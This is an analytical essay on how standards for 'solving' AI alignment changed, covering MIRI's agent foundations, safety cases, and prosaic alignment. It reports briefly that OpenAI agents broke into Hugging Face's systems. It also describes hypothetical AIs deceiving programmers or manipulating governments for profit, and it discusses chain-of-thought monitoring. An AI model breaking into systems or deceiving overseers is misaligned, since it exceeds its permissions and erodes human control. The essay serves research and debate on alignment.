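# Why the standard for solving AI alignment changed: deep learning, shorter timelines, company labs and regulators

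## What a success criterion is, and how to tell why it changed

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people would want, including in situations its makers did not foresee. The stakes are highest with superintelligence, AI far better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task, because people might be unable to correct it if it had the wrong goals. Researchers have worked on the problem since about 2000 without agreeing on what would count as solving it. A success criterion is what someone would have to show before saying that alignment is solved, or solved well enough to proceed.

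Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early answer, using the name Friendly AI for a superintelligence whose goals are good and stay good. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out to describe the design that would produce one. By 2008, in the post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he was describing an AI guaranteed never to alter itself in a way that might change its values, even over "a billion sequential self-modifications". The guarantee would cover the rule the AI uses to choose actions, but not the effects of those actions on the world.

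OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a very different answer on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies to individual training runs. OpenAI wrote that before a developer continues a training run on its most advanced models, it should have structured safety documentation, ideally good enough to count as a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting). OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

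OpenAI was setting conditions for taking the next step, whereas Yudkowsky was describing the finished product, and it did not offer those conditions as a solution to alignment. Three weeks earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Systems that nobody designs in detail

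Those answers differ partly because they were about different kinds of machine. Yudkowsky had in mind a program whose designers understand how its goals work. The leading systems of 2026 are built with deep learning. A deep learning model is a very long list of numbers and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input, such as a passage of text, to compute an output, such as a guess at the next word. The numbers start out random. During training, a computer compares each guess with the actual next word, works out which small change to each number would have improved the guess, and makes those changes. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

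Developers can read every one of these numbers and still not know what the model will do. A typical number affects many behaviours, and each behaviour depends on many numbers, so an inspector can't look up a single number that determines whether the model is honest. Pachocki describes such AI as "grown more than designed" and compares studying its insides to neuroscience, which finds small mechanisms without fully explaining the whole.

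The difficulty for alignment is generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned to situations unlike its training. Developers can reward good behaviour in the cases they thought of, but they have to infer whether it will hold when the model is cleverer than its overseers or computes that nobody is watching. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it can act on general principles even when instructions conflict or the setting is unfamiliar or hostile. He thinks a satisfactory theory of generalisation is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. In the meantime, he says, being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

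### The four parts of a criterion

Someone who says that the standard for alignment has fallen may mean that any of four different things has changed: what the system must be safe for, how confident one must be that it is safe, what kind of evidence counts, or who judges.

Success criteria can differ in scope. *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list post of January 2005, broke Friendly AI into four problems, the first of which was to specify a class of properties such that one could prove a self-improving AI would never leave it, however much it improved. OpenAI's September guidelines have a far narrower scope. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), they cover reinforcement learning but not a model's deployment, either inside or outside the company. Safety cases are limited in scope by definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,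 Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, so a new context needs a new argument.

The confidence required has dropped from proof to tolerable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing an unacceptable risk. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used similar wording in its policy as of 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its commitment to an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Whether a system meets such a standard depends on how much risk is acceptable, which somebody has to decide.

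The deepest change may be in what counts as evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later sought a mathematical theory of alignment, held that confidence in a system would not be enough. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also called for "a solid formal understanding of why that confidence is justified". A developer in 2026 offers test results, records of what its models did, and reports from teams that tried to make the safeguards fail. Even a lot of this evidence may not explain why a model behaved well, which is what MIRI wanted to know.

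The 2005 post proposes that the AI act as judge by scrutinising the whole process that created it and reporting anything a human would call a mistake. OpenAI's guidelines give the job to people. Bu Shuqing of Wallstreetcn reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) that a second employee writes a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case. Senior leaders then review it, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each with a veto over the run. Auditors are to get enough access to check the argument, but the people with the veto are executives of the company that wants the run to go ahead.

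### How far definitions still vary

There are more than two standards for solving AI alignment, not just an old one and a new one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lays out a range in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), starting from two goals, safety and benefits. He defines safety as avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead. He defines benefits as having access to the main good things superintelligence could do, whether or not anyone uses that access.

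Carlsmith defines failing on alignment as failing on Safety, and he describes several ways not to fail. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and stay in control, but cannot safely draw out the agents' main useful abilities. For example, they might dare to use the agents only for mathematics. They solve it if they build the agents, stay in control, and can safely draw out those abilities and so get the benefits. He calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", and he would settle for it if necessary.

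Carlsmith then names five other standards that his definition of solving the problem excludes. "Safety at all scales" means being able to continue safely to the most powerful AI that physics and engineering allow. "Fully competitive safety" means being able to do so while keeping pace with extremely reckless rivals. "Permanent safety" rules out loss of control forever, and "near-term safety" rules it out only for roughly the first few decades. "Complete alignment" requires AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted. Carlsmith's own standard is weak enough that an actor could meet it and still be too late to stop someone else's rogue AI. He replies that the actor would at least have safe superintelligent help, and that people today should not try to settle the whole future in advance.

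These are mostly differences of scope, but they also affect how much confidence is required. The case for complete alignment assumes that a superintelligence will pursue its goals to the extreme and that nobody will be able to correct it. If so, a small error in its values is fatal, and its makers need near certainty before they switch it on. Carlsmith does not accept this assumption. If people can limit what the AI is able to do, train it to respect firm prohibitions, and shut it down when it misbehaves, they can start with less assurance and repair some mistakes later. Much of the disagreement about how high the standard should be is therefore about whether people will still be able to correct the AI. Carlsmith's definition also describes an outcome, so as worded, an actor could meet it by luck, without good grounds for confidence. A company deciding whether to continue a training run doesn't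 yet know the outcome, so it has to rely on those grounds.

### Four causes and three kinds of change

Four explanations for the move recur:

1. Deep learning succeeded, and it produced systems whose goals nobody can read, let alone prove theorems about.
2. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, which left less time for a complete theory.
3. Much safety research moved into companies that sell AI, where a standard strict enough to stop a product costs the researchers' own employer money.
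4. Governments took an interest, and officials need something they can check.

Deep learning's success is mainly an epistemic pressure, meaning a reason to change the criterion that comes from evidence or argument about what is true or achievable. Commercial employment and the needs of officials are institutional pressures, which work through money, jobs, competition, reputation or law, whether or not the evidence has changed. Shorter timelines are harder to classify, because a close deadline affects what researchers can achieve in time but doesn't make a weaker assurance sufficient.

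Before asking which cause was at work, one has to know what changed, because three different things get described as "lowering the bar".

People can come to a new belief about what would be enough to solve alignment. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued that humans don't need to align superintelligence directly if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. His reason was that people can still read and check the work of a researcher at their own level. This is an empirical claim and could be false.

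Changing what to work on is different from changing the success criterion, because people can choose work without believing it is sufficient. Carlsmith leaves near-term safety out of his definition mainly to keep the subject of his essays manageable and technical. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this does not mean he thinks greatly speeding up such research is right for the field.

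Companies have also adopted new rules for when to proceed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system with "High" capability in a tracked area must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A company can adopt such a rule while its staff think alignment is unsolved, because permission to release today's model is not a claim about superintelligence. For example, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic employees, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned, even though its title calls the problem unsolved.

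### Four tests

No single observation can separate a good reason from a convenient one, but four tests help.

The timing test is whether a criterion changed before or after the pressure that might explain the change. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's new law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's rule about "High" capability was already in place in April 2025, so the duty to explain its practices to regulators accounts for the framework better than it accounts for the rule. This inference is only moderately strong, because the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and companies prepare for laws they can see coming.

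The outsider test checks whether people without a commercial incentive changed their minds too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes two who did. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Neither man's position depended on selling a model, which counts against the idea that commercial interest alone explains the new optimism. But Dalrymple revised a forecast, and a person can become more confident that a standard will be met without changing the standard. Other outsiders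 have not softened their views. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, says companies would have to make AI systems millions of times safer to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

A stated reason passes the relevance test if it bears on what would be enough to solve alignment. Leike's reasons pass, because if people can check a human-level AI researcher's work, that is some reason to think such a researcher would be enough. Pachocki's remark that no theory of generalisation is in sight supports relying on tests for now, but it cannot show that tests are adequate. Money is relevant neither to what would be enough nor to what to rely on for now. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that when OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI in November 2026, it mentioned how its own pause in training had hurt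 it competitively. That is a sensible argument for common rules, so that cautious companies do not lose ground to their rivals, but it has no bearing on where the rules should be set.

The bad-news test is whether the standard rises again when the evidence turns bad. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then required its strictest level of security for work involving its Astra models, and kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. OpenAI's standard therefore rose, whereas one that only ever fell would look like a rationalisation. But a public incident brings embarrassment and political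 attention as well as information, so it is hard to say which of them made OpenAI raise its standard. A rise after a bad result that outsiders never heard about would be better evidence that the company was responding to the information.

### When institutions produce the evidence

The two kinds of pressure can also mix, because institutions help decide which evidence exists and who sees it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its models from within the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four, Apollo Research, may publish its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential material,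 including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions. Someone who later changed their mind because of Apollo's reports would be responding to evidence, but the agreement with OpenAI would have limited what evidence the reports could include.

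Sometimes a single decision serves both purposes. OpenAI's first public reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote out the reasoning that led to its answer, called a chain of thought, and the company hid it from users. Pachocki says the main aim was to protect the chain of thought from pressure to look good, so that researchers could keep using it to spot bad intentions. A footnote gives a secondary reason, to stop others from training models on it. The commercial motive does not make the monitoring results less true, but it helped keep the chains of thought from outsiders who might have interpreted them differently.

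## MIRI's search for a mathematical theory, and why it stopped

MIRI wrote down an early and very demanding standard for alignment and spent about two decades trying to meet it. It has never sold an AI model, so it would not have made money from a lenient standard. If standards fall because companies profit from low ones, MIRI's should have stayed roughly the same. It mostly did, although MIRI gave up its plan for meeting it.

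According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into the question, he decided that he had been completely wrong. The institute, then called the Singularity Institute, turned to alignment around 2003.

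### What Friendly AI had to do

By then Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI*, which required the AI to stay friendly however capable it became. He ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since these might work for a while but would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, so safety depended on giving it the right goals.

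Yudkowsky described a perfect Friendly AI as one that "creates zero risk and causes no anxiety in the programmers". A truly perfect one would act well even if every programmer had misunderstood what acting well meant. He offered this as an exercise for the start of a design, before anyone knows which compromises they will have to make, and not as a standard he expected to meet. Still, he urged readers not to give up on it too early.

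Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) listed three problems in building a Friendly AI. The first was keeping a chosen property of the AI's goals fixed while the AI rewrote itself, which Yudkowsky called "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". The second was choosing something nice for the AI to do. The third, which he called the hard part, was finding a way to specify goals that would not wipe out humanity by accident. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

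Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's proposal for the nice thing to do. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A does what he said but doesn't give him what he wanted. The AI would therefore work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes agreed. This was not a majority vote, because a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

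This is about as broad as a success criterion can be, because the AI would help steer the whole future. It did not remain the proposed first step. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as something to do with an extremely advanced AI if you are extremely confident that you can align the AI on complicated targets.

Yudkowsky (2007) also drafted a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He treated Friendly AI there as the problem of choosing a powerful enough optimisation process and giving it the right target. His model was the engineer who uses a rigorous theory to select a design before building it, but MIRI didn't yet have such a theory.

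### Agent foundations

Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI mainly built communities interested in rationality and in threats to human survival. In 2013 it made mathematical research its main work, studying what goals, reasoning and agency are. This research came to be known as agent foundations. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers on topics from decision theory to learning human values.

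Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI explain in the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), why the institute would not settle for testing. They describe an experiment in which researchers used a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed that solution. They argue that a system cleverer than its designers could find far stranger solutions once it left the test environment, so good test results and a feeling that the good behaviour would continue were not enough.

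Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding, meaning they wanted to know precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it. They compared this to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches through a tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large for any computer to search, but without the idea of such a tree it is hard to explain why a practical shortcut should play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for intelligence in general what Shannon had done for chess.

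MIRI was asking for less than a proof that everything would turn out well. It conceded that nobody could explain why a practical smarter-than-human system works before one existed, but MIRI could state the problem properly in advance.

Part of the problem was how a program should make decisions. For example, two copies of a program might play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Neither copy can influence the other, so standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal. But they run the same code and must make the same choice, so each would do better if that choice were cooperation. Handling such cases requires a way to work out what would happen if a program did something it will not in fact do. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory way to do this.

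Another part was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. In practice, a reasoner can have the full plans of a complicated machine and still not have time to work out what it will do. An AI considering the effects of its own code is almost always in this position.

MIRI's researchers also worked on corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it. In one toy version of the problem, the aim is to write preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. The researchers did not think penalising deception would be enough, because an agent could find equally harmful behaviour that fell outside the definition of deception.

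Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems partly because it would be unsafe to leave them to AI. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to do the research that would remove that reason. Soares and Fallenstein were willing to leave other work to early smarter-than-human systems, if people could trust the results.

In an early LessWrong comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI. He thought safety and ability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein already accepted that part of the explanation had to wait for real systems, so the dispute was over how much useful theory could come first. Their chess example doesn't settle that, because Shannon knew exactly what game he was analysing,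 and people had already played it for centuries.

### The problem of approving a successor

Keeping goals fixed through self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had thought relatively straightforward in 2004, raised an awkward logical problem. Suppose an agent, A, reasons in a formal theory T, such as the axioms of arithmetic plus some facts about the world, and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. A can build a more capable successor, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. If A could predict all of B's actions, B would not be any smarter than A, so A cannot check them one at a time and has to approve B on general grounds.

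The obvious argument is that B will do something only if T proves it safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. A can confirm the first claim by reading B's code. The second is the problem, because A has to prove it inside T itself.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, covers claims of exactly this kind. It holds for any consistent or inconsistent theory strong enough to do ordinary reasoning about its own proofs. Write □P for "T proves P". Then:

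If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

Let P be "action x is safe". A doesn't know which actions B will take, so to approve B in general, it must prove □P → P for every action x. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. If T also proved that any action was unsafe, it would be inconsistent and would prove every statement. So A can approve B in this way only if T's proofs of safety don't distinguish safe actions from disastrous ones.

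A could avoid the problem by reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that T is reliable. It could then approve a successor, B, that uses only T. But B would have to give its own successor a theory weaker than T. Under this scheme, an AI meant to survive the billion rewrites that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008 would have to start with a billion extra assumptions and give one up at each rewrite.

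With a solution, A could have become very confident in a successor whose reasoning was as strong as its own, without predicting the successor's actions and without falling into contradiction. B could then have done the same for the next system. This would have supplied one step in an argument that good goals survive self-improvement, but not a way to determine which goals are good. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models and some progress towards versions that use probabilities. They acknowledged that a practical agent would rely on probabilities more than proofs, but said that many of the same obstacles carried over into early probabilistic logics. Deep learning models do not choose their actions by searching for proofs, so even a full solution would have needed much more work before it applied to one.

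### Engineers, and a narrower goal

In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and gave it about half of the institute's research time. The other half stayed with agent foundations, where MIRI was about to announce what it called a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty.

At the end of the following year, MIRI (2017) told donors that it would push harder to try out ideas in code. It wanted to add about ten research staff within two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its budget to grow from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It warned that this work was experimental, and that most things tried in experiments don't work.

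The same appeal shows that MIRI's criterion had become much narrower. MIRI had once wanted the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes. It now wanted the first system to have only the abilities needed for a few concrete tasks that would end the period of greatest danger, an idea close to what people call a pivotal act. Humanity could then take its time over the rest. MIRI thought anyone who rushed to determine the best possible future would make catastrophic mistakes.

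MIRI did not lower its standard of evidence. Developers would need a reasonable account of what all of the system's AGI-grade computation was doing, much as a security expert can explain simply why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. They would have to state and check every basic assumption behind that account, and change the system only in ways that still let them give one. No developer of a leading model in 2026 could do this. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years, so it hoped to steer researchers towards designs that people could understand. The leading companies instead kept scaling up deep learning.

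### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI repeated the statement in its 2024 update. People who cite it as MIRI's admission that agent foundations had failed are reading too much into it. During 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept supporting both programmes on a smaller scale while it looked for better plans. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

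MIRI said it stopped because the work was not making progress fast enough, and that reason fits the dates. Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI's annual expenses between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million and peaked in 2020, the year Soares gave up on the programme (MIRI, 2024). Donors gave MIRI major support in both 2020 and 2021. ChatGPT cannot have been the reason either, since OpenAI released it nearly two years after Soares wrote.

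### Why MIRI turned to policy

In 2023, MIRI made policy its main objective, supported by public communication, and continued research at a lower priority. It said it did this because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its attempts to explain the danger to the public had gone better than it expected.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and those staff now thought it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.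 MIRI's chief executive attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but more likely than anything else.

MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023 on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, raised by one person who said 52. These timelines were shorter than in 2014, when MIRI wrote its agenda on the assumption that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. The poll is good evidence of what MIRI believed, but poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, because it was small and its respondents worked together.

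MIRI does not fit well with the theory that shorter timelines lowered the standard. Its researchers expected AGI soon and wanted an agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until there had been a drastic change in humanity's "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena". This condition is very close to what Soares and Fallenstein had asked for nine years earlier. Having less time made MIRI doubt that anyone would meet the standard, but gave it no reason to think that a lower one would be safe.

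The standard arguably rose in one respect. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human minds first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. MIRI also noticed a practical weakness in its position, because regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to go ahead. Officials need a test they can apply, and after twenty years MIRI could not offer them one for AI. Soares favoured enhancement partly because its success criteria are much clearer.

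Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the institute's priorities in a footnote to the same update. She supported a short-term push on policy, but thought MIRI could contribute more through research over the medium and long term. She wanted more empirical staff and technical work to support regulation, such as finding scientifically sound ways to regulate by metrics. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers in the labs than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. Her plan would have brought MIRI's work closer to the kind of evidence that companies and governments later adopted. MIRI published her objection but chose a different course, which suggests that it had considered the alternative.

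### MIRI since the change

By late 2024 MIRI was building up a communications team and a technical governance team, which studies how governments could regulate or halt AI development. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. It still supported some alignment research, but agent foundations was not among the teams it planned to expand. MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for mathematical research would pay for campaigning, or whether its simpler message would be easier or harder to fund.

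In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. When donors asked that year what their money paid for, an employee, speaking for himself, said that MIRI had produced alignment papers in the past and that its recent output was the governance team's work and the book. He considered agent foundations a clear success in its time because the team's ideas had become basic to how researchers discuss agency. At the start of 2026, MIRI mostly argued for stopping AI development and no longer pursued its old research programme.

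Clara Collier, reviewing the book, objected that the core of MIRI's story had not changed, even though deep learning was completely different from the AI Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. She suggested that models trained on human writing may pick up human values from it. The same employee answered that MIRI's argument had never depended on how people build AI, and that systems nobody designs in detail give even less ground for confidence. That reply explains why deep learning did not change MIRI's standard. It also means that MIRI's view was never very sensitive to the biggest technical change in the field, so its surviving that change is only weak evidence for it.

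### Whether MIRI's pessimism discredited theory

One researcher whom MIRI once supported believes that its pessimism did damage elsewhere. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that nothing in that style could work. Its pessimism also encouraged people to reason that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else.

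This probably happened to some people, but the dates make it a poor explanation of why the field as a whole moved away from theory. MIRI itself had put half its research time into machine learning by 2016, more than four years before Soares announced that anything had failed. Richard Ngo, a critic of the field's direction who is sympathetic to agent foundations, offers a different explanation in *What just happened?*, where he describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm that helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to his retrospective, says the errors he lists include a readiness to trade clear thinking about AGI for conformity with mainstream machine learning. On that account, theory lost people to company research and academic respectability, and would have lost many of them even if MIRI had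 stayed optimistic.

MIRI had concluded that research had gone too slowly to prevent disaster, not that theory doesn't work. That conclusion gives someone who expects more time no reason to give up. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought that even the claim about speed was premature. Perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them started from similar assumptions. The commenter worried that MIRI was too sure its basic concepts were right, and was concluding from them that further efforts were doomed. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea and made rapid progress. Because the attempts on alignment were so few and so similar, it is hard to say whether the problem was beyond reach or MIRI had framed it badly. Several groups have since tried again with different mathematics.

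### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who devised a decision theory that Soares and Fallenstein thought promising, disputes the view that MIRI was careful and was overtaken by a careless industry. He says MIRI's early plan was to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He considers this a serious strategic error and evidence that people in general, including MIRI, are bad at strategy and philosophy. He thinks MIRI would have used more money in 2016 to attempt that plan.

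The older texts support Dai's account of the plan. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 of getting the funding, finding the people and launching a superintelligence before anyone else produced a dangerous one. It is less clear whether MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai's evidence is that MIRI stated such a plan around 2013, that he recalls no clear retraction, and that a former employee told him about an effort to recruit for a push towards AGI. He also accepts that by 2016 MIRI was moving from coherent extrapolated volition to a more limited system. By the end of 2017, MIRI was writing about sharing its insights with leading developers, and it imagined a project that might be anything from a start-up to a multinational collaboration.

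Ngo replies that the plan was at least designed to fail safely. It began with understanding agency, so if the theory never came, nobody would have built anything dangerous. That is roughly what happened, and it is an advantage over a plan that begins by scaling up systems nobody understands. But it protects people only if the researchers can recognise that the theory has failed. A small team might have wrongly convinced itself that it had the theory. Outsiders can check a proof, but deciding whether it proves what matters takes judgement, and under the plan Dai describes, that judgement would have rested with very few people.

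## Prosaic alignment and the success of deep learning

In November 2016, when MIRI was dividing its research time between mathematics and machine learning, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should work mostly on the kind of AI that people already knew how to build. He had written several agent foundations papers and was finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how programs learn from examples. According to a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2021), he joined OpenAI after graduating in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He made the argument before joining OpenAI, so a salary from an AI company is unlikely to explain it.

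### Christiano's argument

Christiano called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. They would take known learning methods, add a great deal of computing power and adjust the settings until it worked. He put the chance of this above 10%. He noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required someone to understand how to think.

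He then imagined that prosaic AGI arrived tomorrow. Its makers would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for the system to increase. Profit is easy to calculate, so they could train an AI to run a business for profit. The AI might make cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. As AI improved, such businesses would become much more powerful than their owners or the police. Nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to train an AI to carry out people's wishes rather than increase some easily computed number.

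Building the system would not teach researchers how to fix this, since by definition it would reveal nothing fundamental about intelligence. They also had little reason to wait, because the alignment proposals of 2016 hardly depended on the unknown engineering details. Even if each possible AI design needed a completely different solution, and the most likely design had a 25% chance of being the real one, an hour spent on that design would be worth at least a quarter as much as an hour spent once the real design was known. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, and prosaic methods were more likely if it came early.

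Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible, and that people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano replied that nobody had shown this, because that would require ruling out every possible solution, and MIRI's arguments were nowhere near that rigorous. If the problem was hopeless, he wanted to know why, because avoiding a catastrophe would then depend on coordination, and AI researchers would want strong evidence before they changed course. He also thought that if the problem was easy, researchers ought to be able to solve it quickly and move on.

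Someone could accept Christiano's whole argument and still think prosaic alignment would probably fail. He had given reasons to change what researchers worked on, but not to lower the standard their solutions had to meet.

### What he kept and what he dropped

Christiano still required methods to keep working as systems become far more capable. MIRI's machine-learning agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), set the same condition and cited him. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, it rejected solutions that depended on the AI's ignorance.

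He also wanted aligned systems to perform nearly as well as unaligned ones. If everyone agreed to use deliberately weakened AI, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few violators might quickly overtake the majority who kept to it. He expected alignment to take extra work, but hoped that this work would grow more slowly than the system did. MIRI needed this condition less in its early years, when it hoped that a careful project would build the first such system.

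Christiano's criterion was narrower than MIRI's. According to *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from the research group AI Impacts, success for MIRI meant guaranteeing that nobody ever created an unaligned intelligence. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. In 2018 he also separated alignment from understanding what humans want and from solving philosophy. He called an AI aligned if its preferences didn't diverge from its operator's, even if it misjudged what the operator wanted.

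AI Impacts also reports that Christiano was optimistic partly because many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. That is some reason to think alignment has a solution, but much weaker reason to think anyone will find it in time, since he saw a significant chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years if prosaic methods could produce it.

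Christiano dropped the requirement that a theory of intelligence come first. In *What just happened?*, Ngo thinks that events have vindicated the forecast behind this, because AGI is now much closer and researchers have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on the way. But he does not think they have vindicated the research strategy. In his view, Christiano treated understanding intelligence as an alternative to prosaic alignment, and so overlooked that researchers might use this understanding to align a neural network others had built without it. This seems right, since alignment work can begin without a theory and still need one to finish.

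### No written goal to verify

MIRI's proofs were supposed to be about a kind of machine that Soares described in a 2017 talk. It had two main parts, an objective that scores every outcome and a procedure that picks the action expected to score highest. If designers had written both parts, they could try to prove that the procedure pursued the objective, or that the objective would survive when the AI rewrote itself. Approving a successor was a problem of this type, because one agent was meant to read another's code and find the rule that governed its actions.

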